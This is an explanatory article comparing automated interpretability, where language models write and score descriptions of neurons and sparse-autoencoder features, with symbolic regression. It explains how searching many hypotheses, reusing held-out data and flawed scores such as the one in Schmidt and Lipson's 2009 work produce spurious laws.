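# Spurious laws and overfitting in machine-generated explanations of neural networks

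## What are machine-generated explanations of neural networks, and what is symbolic regression?

Automated interpretability uses programs, usually language models, to propose and test explanations of what the internal parts of a neural network do. Symbolic regression is an older technique in which a program searches for a formula that fits a set of measurements, choosing both the formula's form and its constants. Automated interpretability produces English sentences about a network, while symbolic regression produces equations about subjects such as planets or fluids, but the procedure is much the same. A machine generates hypotheses, a score ranks them, and people read the highest-ranked ones. Users of symbolic regression have decades of experience with high-ranking formulas that fitted the data but were wrong. Automated interpretability took its present form only in 2023, and how far that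 experience applies to it is an open question.

### The parts of a network

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes a long list of numbers for each token through a stack of layers. Each layer uses the list to compute changes, which it adds to the numbers in the list. Activations are the numbers the model computes while processing a particular text, using its weights, which are numbers fixed by training.

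A *neuron* is a single unit in a layer. It computes a weighted sum of its inputs, passes the sum through a simple non-linear function and outputs one number, its activation. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), gives the example of a neuron whose activation is large whenever the token is "blue" and near zero otherwise. Raising or lowering that activation shifts the model's output towards or away from blue things. The word "blue" would be enough to explain this neuron, but many neurons respond strongly to several apparently unrelated concepts, a property known as polysemanticity.

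An *attention head* moves information between positions in the text. For each token, it computes weights over the tokens so far and adds in information from those tokens in proportion to their weights. One simple kind of head puts nearly all its weight on the previous token, so each position comes to hold a record of the token before it.

Because of polysemanticity, researchers have shifted their focus from neurons towards *features*. A feature is a unit or direction in the activations that researchers take to represent something. A direction is a fixed pattern across many activations. Barez and colleagues mention a direction tied to refusal, which researchers can add to the activations or subtract from them to steer a model towards or away from declining a request.

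A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) finds features in bulk. It is a second network, trained to approximate the activations of the first as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. This can be written h ≈ Dz, where h is the list of activations, the columns of D are the directions, and z holds the strength of each feature, which is nearly always zero. In the standard version, training minimises the average of ‖h − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁ over a large body of text. The first term penalises inaccurate reconstruction and the second penalises using many features at once, with λ setting the balance. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) examines several SAEs, including one with about 131,000 features for Google's model Gemma 2 9b. In these SAEs, fewer than 60 features are active at a time. One feature is active on fragments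 such as "want to quickly circle back" and "were forced to retreat". Training an SAE doesn't name its features, so a person or a program has to look at the fragments and supply a name.

A *circuit* is a subset of a network's components said to carry out a given behaviour. The induction circuit is a small, well-known example with two attention heads. The first, of the kind described above, records at each position which word came before. The second looks for an earlier position whose recorded word matches the current word, and copies the word at that position. So if a text has mentioned Marie Curie and "Marie" appears again, the circuit raises the probability that "Curie" comes next.

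### Generating, scoring and selecting descriptions

The usual starting point for the automated approach is *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023), in which a team at OpenAI used GPT-4 to explain the neurons of GPT-2 XL, a much smaller model. The course notes *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024) describe the procedure. The team ran the subject model (the network under study) on 50,000 texts and selected the 20 texts with the highest activations for each neuron. GPT-4, acting as the explainer, read these texts and activations and wrote a short description of what the neuron responds to. GPT-4 then acted as a simulator, using only the description to predict the neuron's activation on each token of a text. The score was the correlation between predicted and true activations, which is 1 when the two rise and fall in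 exact proportion and 0 when they have no linear relation.

OpenAI's announcement of the work, *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, reports that the team did this for all 307,200 neurons. Over 1,000 of them, or about one in 300, received a description scoring at least 0.8, and the vast majority of descriptions scored poorly. Scores rose when GPT-4 had to generate possible counterexamples and then revise its description based on the neuron's activations on them. The team also searched for directions in the activations that were easier to explain. Starting from a random direction, they alternated between writing a description and adjusting the direction to fit it better, so the search chose what to explain as well as how to describe it. Atkinson and Feucht report that, in the layer used for comparison, directions found this way scored 0.718 on average, compared with 0.147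 for the neurons.

Paulo and colleagues adapted the scheme to SAE features, and their version shows the steps of the pipeline plainly.

1. *Collect.* They ran the subject model and its SAE over 10 million tokens of web text and recorded where each feature was active.
2. *Propose.* For each feature, the language model Llama 3.1 70b Instruct received 40 excerpts of 32 tokens, with the active tokens highlighted and their strengths listed. For the feature that responds to "circle back" and "retreat" it wrote a description along the lines of prepositions and verbs of directional movement, often with a sense of return or reversal.
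3. *Score.* A language model acting as judge received the description and a fresh set of excerpts, some on which the feature was active and some on which it was not (one of these concerned frozen pizzas and snacks). The *detection score* measures how well the judge, knowing only the description, picks out the active ones. A companion test, fuzzing, works on single tokens: the judge has to decide whether the highlighting in an excerpt falls on the right words.
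4. *Select.* Users keep the descriptions that score well and set the others aside.

Paulo and colleagues estimate that writing descriptions this way costs 200 dollars per million features. They also found that choices made in the first two steps affect the result. An explainer that sees only the strongest examples tends to write a concise description that misses the weaker ones, while examples drawn evenly from the whole range of strengths can lead to a description too broad to mean much.

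When the explainer writes one description per feature, selection happens across features, because people go on to use the well-described ones. When it writes several, the score also determines which description of each feature is kept.

By 2026 three forms of the method are in use. The simplest is one-shot labelling, in which the explainer reads its examples once and answers. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), the explainer was given up to ten of the strongest examples for each feature, plus five from each quarter of the range of activations. Two models, one from the Qwen family and one from Mistral, each wrote descriptions and tested the other's. The test examples came from separate articles and included up to 50 active and 50 inactive excerpts per feature, as well as a harder set of inactive excerpts on which a similar feature was active. Neuronpedia, a public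 website that catalogues features, offers a simpler method that uses 24 tokens around the point of highest activation, the most active token, and the ten output words most strongly linked to the feature. In the explanation displayed for one feature of the model Qwen3.5-4B, the explainer lists the most active tokens ("man", "Raider", "-Men", "Wolf") and the texts around them, which mention Tomb Raider fans and a Hitman video game. It then concludes that the pattern "seems to be related to named entities", particularly fictional characters or series.

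The second form is an agent that works in rounds. The agent in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) can write a hypothesis about a feature, use the results to write another, rank them all on test data and repeat. The third form is a trained explainer. In *SAEVerbalizer*, Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) insert a feature's direction into a language model's activations and train the model's later layers to put the direction into words. Once trained, the explainer needs no example texts. Barez and colleagues note that automation has also moved from single features to whole circuits, with programs that find a circuit's components and explain what the circuit does.

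### Searching for formulas

In ordinary regression, a person chooses the form of an equation, such as a straight line, and the computer finds the constants. In symbolic regression, the computer searches for the form as well. Virgolin and Pissis (2022), in *Symbolic Regression is NP-hard*, use gravitation as an example. Given measurements of two masses, the distance between them and the force, a program would ideally find F = G·m₁m₂/r², including the value of G.

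In symbolic regression, the user first chooses a set of building blocks: operators with two arguments (such as + and ×), operators with one (such as sine or the exponential), input variables and constants. The search space contains every formula these blocks can form. The task is to find the formula f in that space with the smallest loss L(y, f(x)), where y is the measured values, f(x) is the formula's predictions, and L is usually the mean squared error. Virgolin and Pissis proved that this problem is NP-hard, so no algorithm can solve every case in polynomial time unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. Practical programs therefore either restrict the space severely or search it by rules of thumb, with no guarantee of finding the best formula.

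Programs commonly store a formula as an expression tree. Operators sit at the branching points, variables and constants at the leaves, and the length of the formula is the number of nodes. The formula x·x − 0.28 has five:

```
        +
       / \
      ×   −0.28
     / \
    x   x
```

Programs for finding equations in data go back to the 1970s, but the technique took its best-known form around 1990, when the computer scientist John Koza applied genetic programming to it. The program starts with a population of random trees and gives each a fitness, a score based on how well its output matches the data. Fitter trees are more likely to survive and to supply material for the next generation. The program makes new trees by crossover, which exchanges branches between two trees, and by mutation, which alters a branch at random. If crossover replaces the leaf −0.28 in the tree above with the branch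 cos(z) from another tree, the result is x·x + cos(z). Many current programs also use ordinary curve fitting. Kronberger, de França and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding Multi-Objective Genetic Programming with Description Length Improves Symbolic Regression Solutions*, tune the constants of every candidate by least squares before scoring it, so that the evolutionary search can be used mainly to find the equation's form.

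A longer formula can nearly always achieve a somewhat smaller error, so many programs return a list of the best formula at each length. The following entries come from a demonstration run on 100 noise-free points generated from y = x² + 2.54·cos(z) − 0.5, with three other input variables that do not affect y.

| Nodes | Best formula found | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.43 | 42.35 |
| 3 | x·x | 3.44 |
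| 5 | x·x − 0.28 | 3.36 |
| 6 | x·x + cos(z) | 1.37 |

The generating formula has ten nodes and would bring the error to zero. Such a list is a Pareto front, which contains only formulas that no other candidate dominates. One formula dominates another if it is at least as good in both error and length and strictly better in one of them. *DeSyR* (2026), a method for recovering the solutions of differential equations, uses this ordering, as do most programs of the last decade or so.

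Someone still has to choose a formula from the list, usually the most accurate, the shortest, or the one at the "knee" of the curve, beyond which extra length adds little accuracy. *EvoMO-SR* (2026) compares these three rules. It is also one of the systems that use a language model to help evolve the formulas, so the two fields have begun to share hypothesis generators. In *Symbolic Emulators for Cosmology* (2025), which aims to replace slow cosmological calculations with quick formulas, the researchers read every formula on the front and chose by hand. They also note that runs with identical settings but different starting populations can produce very different expressions.

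### The two methods side by side

| | Symbolic regression | Automated interpretability |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate | A formula | A description in words, or a circuit |
| Search procedure | Genetic programming or another search over expression trees | A language model writes one or more descriptions, sometimes with revision or experiments |
| Score | Error on the data, often weighed against length | Agreement between a unit's real activations and those a judge predicts from the description |
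| Data | Measurements of some system | Texts and the activations they produce in the subject model |
| Typical error | A wrong form, or a superfluous term, that fits over the measured range | A description that is too broad, or that reflects something the example texts happen to share |

The columns match only loosely in how predictions are made. Anyone who evaluates a formula gets the same number, but a description needs a reader to turn it into a prediction, so its score depends on the reader as well as the description. The supply of data also differs, since an astronomer may have a fixed set of observations, while a researcher with access to the subject model can run it on as many new texts as the budget allows.

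### What makes a law spurious

A *spurious law* is a hypothesis that scores well on the data used to choose it but wrongly describes the process that produced those data. The five-node formula in the demonstration run meets this definition. Its squared error is 92 per cent lower than that of the best single constant, which would count as a good fit in many fields. But the formula omits z, and its constant, −0.28, is not in the generating formula. It is the average, over these 100 points, of the sum of the cosine term and the true constant. The formula is adequate for rough predictions of y, but it becomes a spurious law when someone treats it as an explanation of how y is produced.

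The term "spurious law" is broader than overfitting, in which a model follows the random noise in its data and then does badly on new data. A spurious law can still do well on new data from the same source. If the programmer had set z to 0 for every point, x² + 2.04 would have fitted the data without any error, and it would also have fitted every new point where z was 0.

For a description of a neuron or feature, the process in question is the computation inside the network. Suppose the explainer's excerpts for the "blue" neuron all came from travel writing that uses the word only in passages about the sea. "Descriptions of the sea" would match the excerpts and score well on other pages of the same books, but it would fail on a passage about a blue car. OpenAI acknowledged in 2023 that its descriptions capture a correlation between text and activation but not the mechanism behind it, so even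 a high-scoring description could do very poorly on other kinds of text.

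## Why does searching through more hypotheses produce more false ones?

A description of a neuron can be wrong because its excerpts all came from one kind of book, as with the "sea" description of the "blue" neuron. It can also be wrong when the researcher drew the excerpts fairly, because a few wrong descriptions will match any small set of excerpts by chance. The more descriptions an explainer tries, the more likely it is that at least one wrong description matches by chance, and a procedure that keeps the highest-scoring description will tend to keep that one. This is search-induced overfitting, in which the best-scoring of many candidates scores well partly by chance.

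### The best of many worthless candidates

Suppose an investor asks would-be advisers to predict whether the market will rise or fall on each of 14 days, and hires anyone who is right at least 11 times. An adviser who guesses by tossing a coin has 2¹⁴ = 16,384 equally likely sequences of guesses, 470 of which have at least 11 correct. The adviser therefore passes with probability p = 470/16,384, or about 0.0287, so this is a fairly strict test of one adviser.

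Now suppose that n coin-tossers apply. Each fails with probability 1 − p. If their guesses are independent, all of them fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the best of them passes with probability

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

The chance that at least one adviser passes is 0.25 with ten advisers and 0.58 with thirty, even though the test is just as hard and none of them can predict anything. The investor's mistake is to judge the best of thirty advisers by a pass mark meant for one.

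The investor may hire someone worthless, which is a false pass, and will also tend to expect too much of the winner, even if the winner is good. Thirty equally skilled advisers would still finish with different scores, and whoever came top would probably do less well the following year. *Why Is Rule Learning Optimistic and How to Correct It* makes this point about programs that learn if-then rules from data. Even if the estimate of each rule's quality is unbiased on its own, the estimate for the rule that wins the comparison is too high.

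The size of the inflation depends on how noisy the scores are. In *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026) write each score as R = μ + ε, where μ is the candidate's true quality and ε is a normally distributed error with standard deviation σ. If n candidates have equal quality and n is large, the top score exceeds that quality by roughly σ√(2 ln n). Going from 100 candidates to 10,000 raises this excess only from about 3.0σ to 4.3σ, while halving σ halves it at any n.

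In symbolic regression, the number of hypotheses n is large. A genetic-programming run with a population of 1,000 formulas scores up to 100,000 formulas over 100 generations, not counting the many values it tries for the constants in each one.

### Fifty descriptions of one neuron

The same sum applies to a test like the one behind the detection score. In this example, the test uses 20 texts, ten of which activate the neuron. A worthless description doesn't help the judge, so each verdict is effectively a coin toss. Of the 1,048,576 possible sets of verdicts, 21,700 contain 15 or more correct ones. If the pass mark is 15, a worthless description passes with probability 0.0207.

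If a worthless description has a 0.0207 chance of passing the test, the chance that at least one of 50 independent worthless descriptions passes is 1 − (1 − 0.0207)⁵⁰, or about 0.65. If an explainer writes 50 such descriptions for each of 10,000 features and never finds a correct one, roughly 6,500 features will end up with a worthless label that passed the test. With one description per feature, the number would be about 207.

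The share of false labels in a catalogue depends on how many correct descriptions it also contains. Suppose the explainer finds a correct description for 1,000 of the 10,000 features, and these always pass. With one attempt at each of the other 9,000, about 186 false descriptions also pass, and 16 per cent of the labels in the catalogue are false. With 50 attempts at each, about 5,800 pass and the share is 85 per cent. The test and the pass mark are the same in both cases, and a reader who looks only at the finished catalogue cannot tell how many attempts were made.

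The second error is overstating a description's accuracy. The best of 50 worthless descriptions gets 14.9 of 20 texts right on average, an apparent accuracy of 75 per cent when its true accuracy is 50 per cent. The same happens with useful descriptions. If all 50 were 70 per cent accurate, the best would get 18.2 texts right on average, and a researcher who reported that score would be claiming 91 per cent accuracy for a description that is useful but only 70 per cent accurate.

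Using many more than 20 texts would make lucky passes much rarer. With 100 texts and a pass mark of 75, a worthless description passes about three times in ten million, so all 500,000 attempts in the example would probably produce no false passes. But a longer test reduces only the errors due to luck, and the "sea" description would pass at any length.

### Candidates that share their luck

Fifty descriptions from one language model are rarely independent. An explainer that reads the same excerpts 50 times may write "words about the sea", "marine vocabulary" and "nautical terms", and a judge will treat these much alike. If one of them matches the test texts by luck, so do the others. If all 50 descriptions paraphrase one idea, they amount to one attempt, and the chance of a false pass falls back to 0.02. If they include ten paraphrases of each of five ideas, the chance is about 0.10, or about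 1,000 false passes among the 10,000 features instead of 6,500.

So the figure of 6,500 is close to an upper limit for 50 descriptions under this test. The number that matters is the number of different ideas, which is hard to know. In genetic programming, most new formulas share large branches with their parents, so 100,000 formulas are equivalent to far fewer independent ones, but counting them doesn't show how many. Agreement among similar descriptions is also less informative, because ten that all pass may reflect a single coincidence.

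Dependence between the *texts* instead raises the chance that a worthless description passes. Suppose the 20 texts are ten pairs of neighbouring passages from the same article, and the judge is always either right about both passages in a pair or wrong about both. The test then amounts to ten coin tosses instead of 20. To reach the pass mark, a worthless description needs correct verdicts on at least eight pairs, which happens with probability 0.055. The chance that at least one of 50 independent descriptions passes rises from 0.65 to 0.94. A pipeline can easily have both dependent candidates and dependent texts.

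Dependence between features does not change the average number of false passes. But if many features are tested on the same few texts, the total varies more from one run to the next, so a single run with few false passes is weak evidence that the procedure is sound.

### When a wider search gives a worse answer

A wider search doesn't necessarily produce a worse winner. In the idealised case where all candidates come from the same source and their scores have normal errors of the same size, a higher score always indicates higher expected quality. Adding candidates then makes the winning score more misleading, but the winner is on average at least as good as before. A wider search makes the winner worse only if there is some further fault, for instance if later candidates are worse than earlier ones or some candidates have noisier scores than others.

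Quinlan and Cameron-Jones (1995), in *Oversearching and Layered Search in Empirical Learning*, studied programs that learn classification rules of the form "if these conditions hold, the example belongs to this class". On many of the real-world datasets they tried, searching more extensively for rules lowered accuracy on new examples. They called this oversearching.

*GPU-Accelerated Parameter Optimization for Classification Rule Learning* (Harris, Panangadan and Prasanna, 2016) describes beam search, which rule learners commonly use, and recounts an explanation for why wider searches find more false rules. The program starts with an empty rule and adds one condition at a time. At each length, it keeps the best b rules and extends only those. With b = 1 this is hill-climbing, and with no limit on b it examines every rule. Quinlan and Cameron-Jones suspected that any training set contains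 "fluke theories", which fit the data well but predict badly. A narrow search tends to find good rules early, after examining a small part of the space, so a disproportionate share of the rules added by a wider search are flukes.

The problem is worse when some hypotheses have noisier scores than others. Quinlan and Cameron-Jones ranked rules by the Laplace estimate, which is (positive examples covered + 1) / (all examples covered + 2). A rule that covers three examples, all positive, scores 4/5 = 0.80. A rule that covers 90 examples, 70 of them positive, scores 71/92 = 0.77 and ranks lower. But if half the examples in the dataset are positive, a worthless rule that covers three examples has a one-in-eight chance of a perfect record, while getting 70 out of 90 by luck is practically impossible. There are a great many narrow rules, so a wide search will find plenty with perfect records.

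Quinlan and Cameron-Jones still favored some search beyond the minimum. Their method, layered search, begins with the narrowest beam and widens it step by step, stopping when two widenings in a row fail to find a better rule. Its results were often more accurate than those of a greedy search or a moderately wide beam.

Later work found the effect less general than the 1995 result suggested. Janssen and Fürnkranz (2008), in *A Re-Evaluation of the Over-Searching Phenomenon in Inductive Rule Learning*, pointed out that the earlier study had used only one scoring rule and no truly exhaustive search. They tested nine scoring rules on 22 datasets, using beam searches of increasing width and then an exhaustive search. As the search widened, average accuracy with the Laplace estimate varied within about one percentage point, with no steady trend. Accuracy rose with the odds ratio and fell with the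 more elaborate relative cost measure, but the lowest average for the relative cost measure (above 80 per cent) was still higher than the highest for the odds ratio (below 79). Janssen and Fürnkranz note that the scores that gained from extra search were typically ones that did badly in hill-climbing, so part of the gain was recovery from a poor start.

*Real-valued All-Dimensions search* (2013) found that searching more can also improve accuracy. In 194 comparisons with hill-climbing, exhaustive search significantly improved accuracy in 32 and never significantly reduced it. One likely reason is that its rules had to match a minimum number of examples, which excludes the narrow rules most likely to look accurate by chance. Harris and colleagues also found that, on 1,000 synthetic datasets, tuning the beam width alone gave no clear improvement over a standard setting. Tuning it together with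 the score's preference for widely applicable rules gave 511 wins and 416 losses against that setting.

The evidence from rule learning therefore suggests that wide search does harm when the score doesn't separate flukes from good candidates, and can help when it does.

Dalal and colleagues' experiments extend this to language models, though they search over reasoning steps rather than explanations of networks. Three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters answered 5,975 questions in ten subjects. At each step, a beam of width k produced k² possible continuations, and a scorer chose which k to keep. One scorer was perplexity, which is lower when the model assigns its own text a higher probability. The other was a second model trained to score the correctness of each step.

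| Model | Change with perplexity scoring, width 4 against width 1 | Change with the trained judge |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | about 0 points | +3.4 points |
| Llama | −5.4 points | +6.2 points |
| Mistral | −3.9 points | +8.9 points |

The gains with the better scorer are more convincing than the fall with perplexity. Each figure averages three runs, and the standard error for Llama with perplexity at width 4 is 3.4 points, so a fall of 5.4 points could be largely noise.

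Dalal and colleagues also derive a limit on useful search. If the correct candidate is better than the wrong ones by Δ, they predict that search helps up to a pool of about 1 + exp(Δ²/2σ²) candidates. That is between two and three candidates for Δ = σ, about eight for Δ = 2σ, and about 90 for Δ = 3σ. The formula makes the deliberately pessimistic assumption that a pool of any size contains only one correct candidate, so every candidate that a wider search adds is wrong. An explainer with a fair chance of producing a correct description at each attempt could benefit from searching further. But if a feature has no short correct description, every attempt adds another wrong one, and assuming even one correct candidate is too optimistic.

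### Why a held-out set stops protecting

The standard protection is to test the hypothesis on a *held-out set*, data that played no part in producing it, such as the fresh excerpts used to compute the detection score. The explainer finished its description before anyone looked at those excerpts, so a chance fit to the earlier ones does not raise its score on the new ones.

The protection weakens as soon as the held-out set influences a choice. If a researcher scores all 50 descriptions on the held-out texts and keeps the best, those texts play the same role as the 20-text test in the example, and the chance of a false pass is again 0.65. The researcher at least knows there were 50 candidates and can correct for that. Revising descriptions is more dangerous, because each new one depends on how the earlier ones scored.

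Suppose an explainer starts with a worthless description that gets ten of the 20 texts right. It repeatedly makes a small change that flips the judge's verdict on one random text, and keeps the change only if the score rises. A change helps with probability 10/20 when ten are right, 9/20 when eleven are right, and so on, so the description reaches 15 right after about 13 changes on average. Reaching 15 by drawing new worthless descriptions would take about 48 attempts. An explainer that can read the texts it got wrong needs only five changes, each adding a clause such as "but not in recipes". The final description fits the held-out set well but does no better than chance on other texts.

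*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) treats the problem generally. It calls an analysis *adaptive* if the choice of each hypothesis depends on earlier results from the same data. One argument in the paper counts the possible histories of answers. If the answers an analyst has received can be written in k bits, there are at most 2ᵏ histories, and each may lead to a different next hypothesis. If any one hypothesis, fixed in advance, would mislead with probability at most β, the one the analyst reaches misleads with probability at most 2ᵏβ. Ten answers of "pass" or "fail" allow 1,024 histories, while ten whole-number scores from 0 to 20 allow about 17 trillion. This bound is a worst case, and ordinary revision may do far less harm, but it explains why detailed answers can make a held-out set become unreliable sooner than coarse ones.

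Their demonstration uses random data, with 10,000 training examples and 10,000 held-out examples. Each example has 10,000 random attributes and a label of +1 or −1 decided by a coin toss, so no classifier can be right more than half the time in the long run. The analyst looks for attributes that correlate with the label and, as a precaution, keeps only those whose correlation has the same sign and exceeds one standard deviation in both sets. The analyst then classifies examples by a vote of the 500 remaining attributes with the strongest training correlations. Over 100 repetitions, this classifier was more than 63 per cent accurate on both the training set and the held-out set.

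The 13 points arose because the check against the held-out set selected attributes that happened to correlate with the labels there, and the vote added up these chance correlations. A chance correlation exceeds one standard deviation in a given direction about 16 per cent of the time, so roughly 500 attributes (10,000 × 2 × 0.16²) do so in both sets with matching signs. Each has an accidental held-out correlation of about 0.015, which is useless alone. Together, the 500 shift the vote towards the right label by an average of 7.6, against random variation of about 22, so the vote is right 63 per cent of the time on the held-out examples.

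Dwork and colleagues mainly show that an analyst can safely reuse held-out data if they learn little from each check. If a hypothesis does about as well on the held-out data as on the training data, their procedure only confirms this. Otherwise, it reports the held-out score with noise added. The number of hypotheses it can validate grows exponentially with the size of the held-out set, provided that few of them overfit.

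Testing hypotheses can take much more held-out data when they are chosen adaptively than when they are fixed in advance. For m hypotheses fixed in advance, the data needed grows with the logarithm of m. For m hypotheses chosen adaptively, it grows with the square root of m under the computationally efficient method in *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014), and no such method can do much better in the worst case. Going from 100 hypotheses to 10,000 therefore roughly doubles the data needed in the first case and multiplies it by ten in the second. The worst case is an analyst who is trying to overfit, and an explainer that revises to raise its score may come closer to that than a careful scientist does.

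Recent systems in which language models generate hypotheses include precautions against these effects. *Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery* (2025) describes an AI scientist that tests five possible improvements to a classifier, each at the usual 5 per cent threshold. If the tests are independent and none of the improvements works, the chance of at least one false discovery is 23 per cent. In the same example, a program that writes its own code can easily load the validation data during the optimisation step by mistake. The system has then already used its test data, so the resulting p-value is meaningless.

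*Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) tests machine-written hypotheses on held-out judgments and adjusts the threshold as new hypotheses arrive. It estimates that detecting even a moderate effect under a strict threshold takes a few hundred judgments. In *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (2026), an agent searches for behaviours of a target model. In one version, a separate call with no memory of earlier rounds writes the test questions, and the component that selects hypotheses receives only coarse categories of results, never the model's outputs. This restriction fits the counting argument, since coarse categories carry few bits.

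No published study appears to have measured how large the effect is for language models that explain networks. A researcher could measure it by letting an explainer revise its descriptions against one set of excerpts for a fixed number of rounds, then scoring the final versions on fresh excerpts and reporting how much the scores drop.

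## How has symbolic regression arrived at wrong laws that fitted the data?

Besides luck, a search can arrive at false formulas because its score rewards meaningless ones, and a larger test set does not fix that. This problem arose with one of the best-known results in symbolic regression. In *Distilling Free-Form Natural Laws from Experimental Data*, Schmidt and Lipson (2009) reported that their program had found the energy laws of several simple machines from recordings of their motion, "without any prior knowledge about physics, kinematics, or geometry". Christopher Hillar and Friedrich Sommer then proved that the general scoring formula published with the paper gives every candidate the same score.

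### A search for what stays constant

Schmidt and Lipson recorded laboratory devices with motion-tracking cameras. The simplest was a mass sliding between springs on an air track, and the hardest was a double pendulum, in which a second arm hangs from the end of the first. They computed positions or angles, velocities and sometimes accelerations from the recordings. A genetic-programming search then built formulas of up to 128 nodes from these variables and constants, using addition, subtraction, multiplication, sine and cosine.

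Schmidt and Lipson wanted to find a conserved quantity, a combination of variables that stays constant while the variables themselves change, rather than a formula that predicts one variable from the others. For a frictionless pendulum one metre long, with angle θ from the vertical and angular velocity ω, one such quantity is ω² − 19.6·cos θ. This is the pendulum's energy, apart from a constant factor. As the pendulum falls, ω² rises and −19.6·cos θ drops by the same amount.

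Scoring a formula by how little its value varies over the recording fails, because many formulas are constant for reasons unrelated to the pendulum. The expression sin²θ + cos²θ equals 1 at every angle. Others are nearly constant, such as 4.56 + 1/(100 + x²), which changes by only 0.0001 as x goes from 0 to 1. Infinitely many of these trivial invariants exist, and some are much shorter than the formula for the energy, so a search tends to reach them first.

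In *Symbolic Regression of Implicit Equations*, Schmidt and Lipson (2010) tried to exclude formulas that fitted the data without describing it. An implicit equation has the form f(x, y) = 0, such as x² + y² − 16 = 0 for a circle of radius 4. When they rewarded formulas for being zero at every data point, the search converged almost immediately on expressions like x − x. They added a step that simplified each formula and rejected it if the result was zero, but the search then found identities that the step could not simplify, such as (x − 1) − (x² − 2x + 1)/(x − 1). Next they rewarded formulas for being non-zero away from the data, and got formulas like 1/(1 + x²), which is close to zero over most of the data.

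Their last direct method solved each candidate equation numerically and measured how far its solutions lay from the data points. This was slow, and most runs got stuck on partial answers. A typical one followed only the left and bottom sides of a circle. In 20 runs of an hour each, the direct methods never found the equation of the circle.

### Comparing slopes

The method that worked compares slopes instead of values. Take two variables, x and y, recorded over time. The data give a measured slope Δx/Δy, the change in x per unit change in y from one moment to the next. A candidate formula f(x, y) also implies a slope. Write f_x for the rate at which f changes when only x changes, and f_y for the same with y. If f stays constant along the path, then f_x·dx + f_y·dy = 0, and therefore

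dx/dy = −f_y / f_x.

For f = x² + y², the implied slope dx/dy is −y/x, the slope of a circle. Trivial invariants fail the test. For sin²x + cos²x, both partial derivatives are zero, so the implied slope is 0/0 and the formula predicts nothing. For 1/(100 + x²), the partial derivative with respect to y is zero, so the formula implies that x stays constant as y changes, which contradicts the data.

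The score is the negative average of log(1 + |measured slope − implied slope|) over the data points. A perfect formula scores zero and worse ones score below zero. With this score, Schmidt and Lipson found the circle in all 20 runs, each in under a minute. Every run on five harder problems, including a pendulum hanging from a spring, also succeeded. These were simulated systems whose equations the researchers knew in advance.

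### A score that every formula passes

Systems with more than two variables need a more general rule. Schmidt and Lipson's supplement to the 2009 article points out that when x changes, other variables may change with it, so a derivative with respect to x should include their effect. It therefore treats a pair of variables as linked and replaces the two simple rates with

D_x f = f_x + f_y·(dy/dx)

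D_y f = f_y + f_x·(dx/dy),

where dy/dx and dx/dy come from the data. The implied slope is now D_y f / D_x f. The program can compute it for every way of pairing the variables, and the formula receives the score of its worst pairing.

In *Comment on the Article "Distilling Free-Form Natural Laws from Experimental Data"*, Hillar and Sommer (2012) showed that this implied slope always equals the measured one. Multiplying D_x f by dx/dy gives f_x·(dx/dy) + f_y, which is D_y f. So the ratio D_y f / D_x f equals dx/dy for every f, except where D_x f is zero and the ratio is undefined.

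Suppose the measured slope dx/dy is 2 at some moment, so dy/dx is ½. A formula with f_x = 3 and f_y = 5 gives D_y f = 5 + 3·2 = 11 and D_x f = 3 + 5·½ = 5.5, and the ratio is 2. A different formula with f_x = −1 and f_y = 4 gives 4 − 2 = 2 and −1 + 2 = 1, and the ratio is again 2. The ratio is meant to predict the slope, but it is computed from the measured slope, and the formula's own terms cancel. Every formula therefore has zero error, and the energy of the system scores no better than a random expression.

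A worked example in the supplement calculates the implied slope for the energy of the double pendulum, cancels terms and arrives at the measured slope. The supplement presents this match as confirmation that the method is correct, but Hillar and Sommer observe that any other function would have led to the same result. Repeating the calculation with a formula known to be wrong would have revealed the fault, whereas testing on held-out data would not, because the identity holds on new data too.

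Hillar and Sommer also used Schmidt and Lipson's recordings of an oscillating mass to score formulas of the form αv² + βxv² + γx² with different constants, where x is position and v is velocity. The published score was flat. Their own score, built from Hamilton's equations (the equations of motion written in terms of energy), peaked at ½v² + 3x², which has the correct form for the oscillator's energy. The test confirms the algebra but does not show what the original program computed, because for systems with two variables, like this one, the supplement gives the simpler score, which does work.

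### What the program probably computed

A flat score cannot guide a search, but the program returned recognisable laws even for the double pendulum, so it must have used something other than the printed formula. In the supplement, the researchers mention "variations" of that formula in which they changed the signs of the slopes or took absolute values, although sign changes alone would not remove the cancellation. Hillar and Sommer think the program probably used the simple rates f_x and f_y for larger systems as well. The 2010 chapter presents the score as a ratio of simple derivatives, which fits their guess.

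With that repair the score does distinguish between formulas, but it does not single one out. For a position x with velocity v and acceleration a, it requires

a·f_v + v·f_x = 0.

The energy H and any smooth function g(H) satisfy this condition, because the chain rule multiplies both terms by the same factor, g′(H). H, H² and e^H therefore all get a perfect score. None of them is a false law, since each is constant whenever H is. But the data and the score do not explain why the program reported H rather than another function of H. Hillar and Sommer suggest that the limit on formula size favoured it.

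They also object to the claim that the program had no prior knowledge of physics. The repaired condition follows from Hamilton's equations, so the score contains physics, and they conclude that the claim "appears to be false". This objection is stronger for systems with several masses than for a single mass. For a single mass, the condition only requires that f not change over time, since df/dt = v·f_x + a·f_v, and it assumes only that v is the rate of change of x. With several masses, a conserved quantity only needs the sum of these terms over all the masses to be zero. The repaired score is stricter because it looks at one pair of variables at a time, and Hamilton's equations are needed to explain why energy should meet that requirement.

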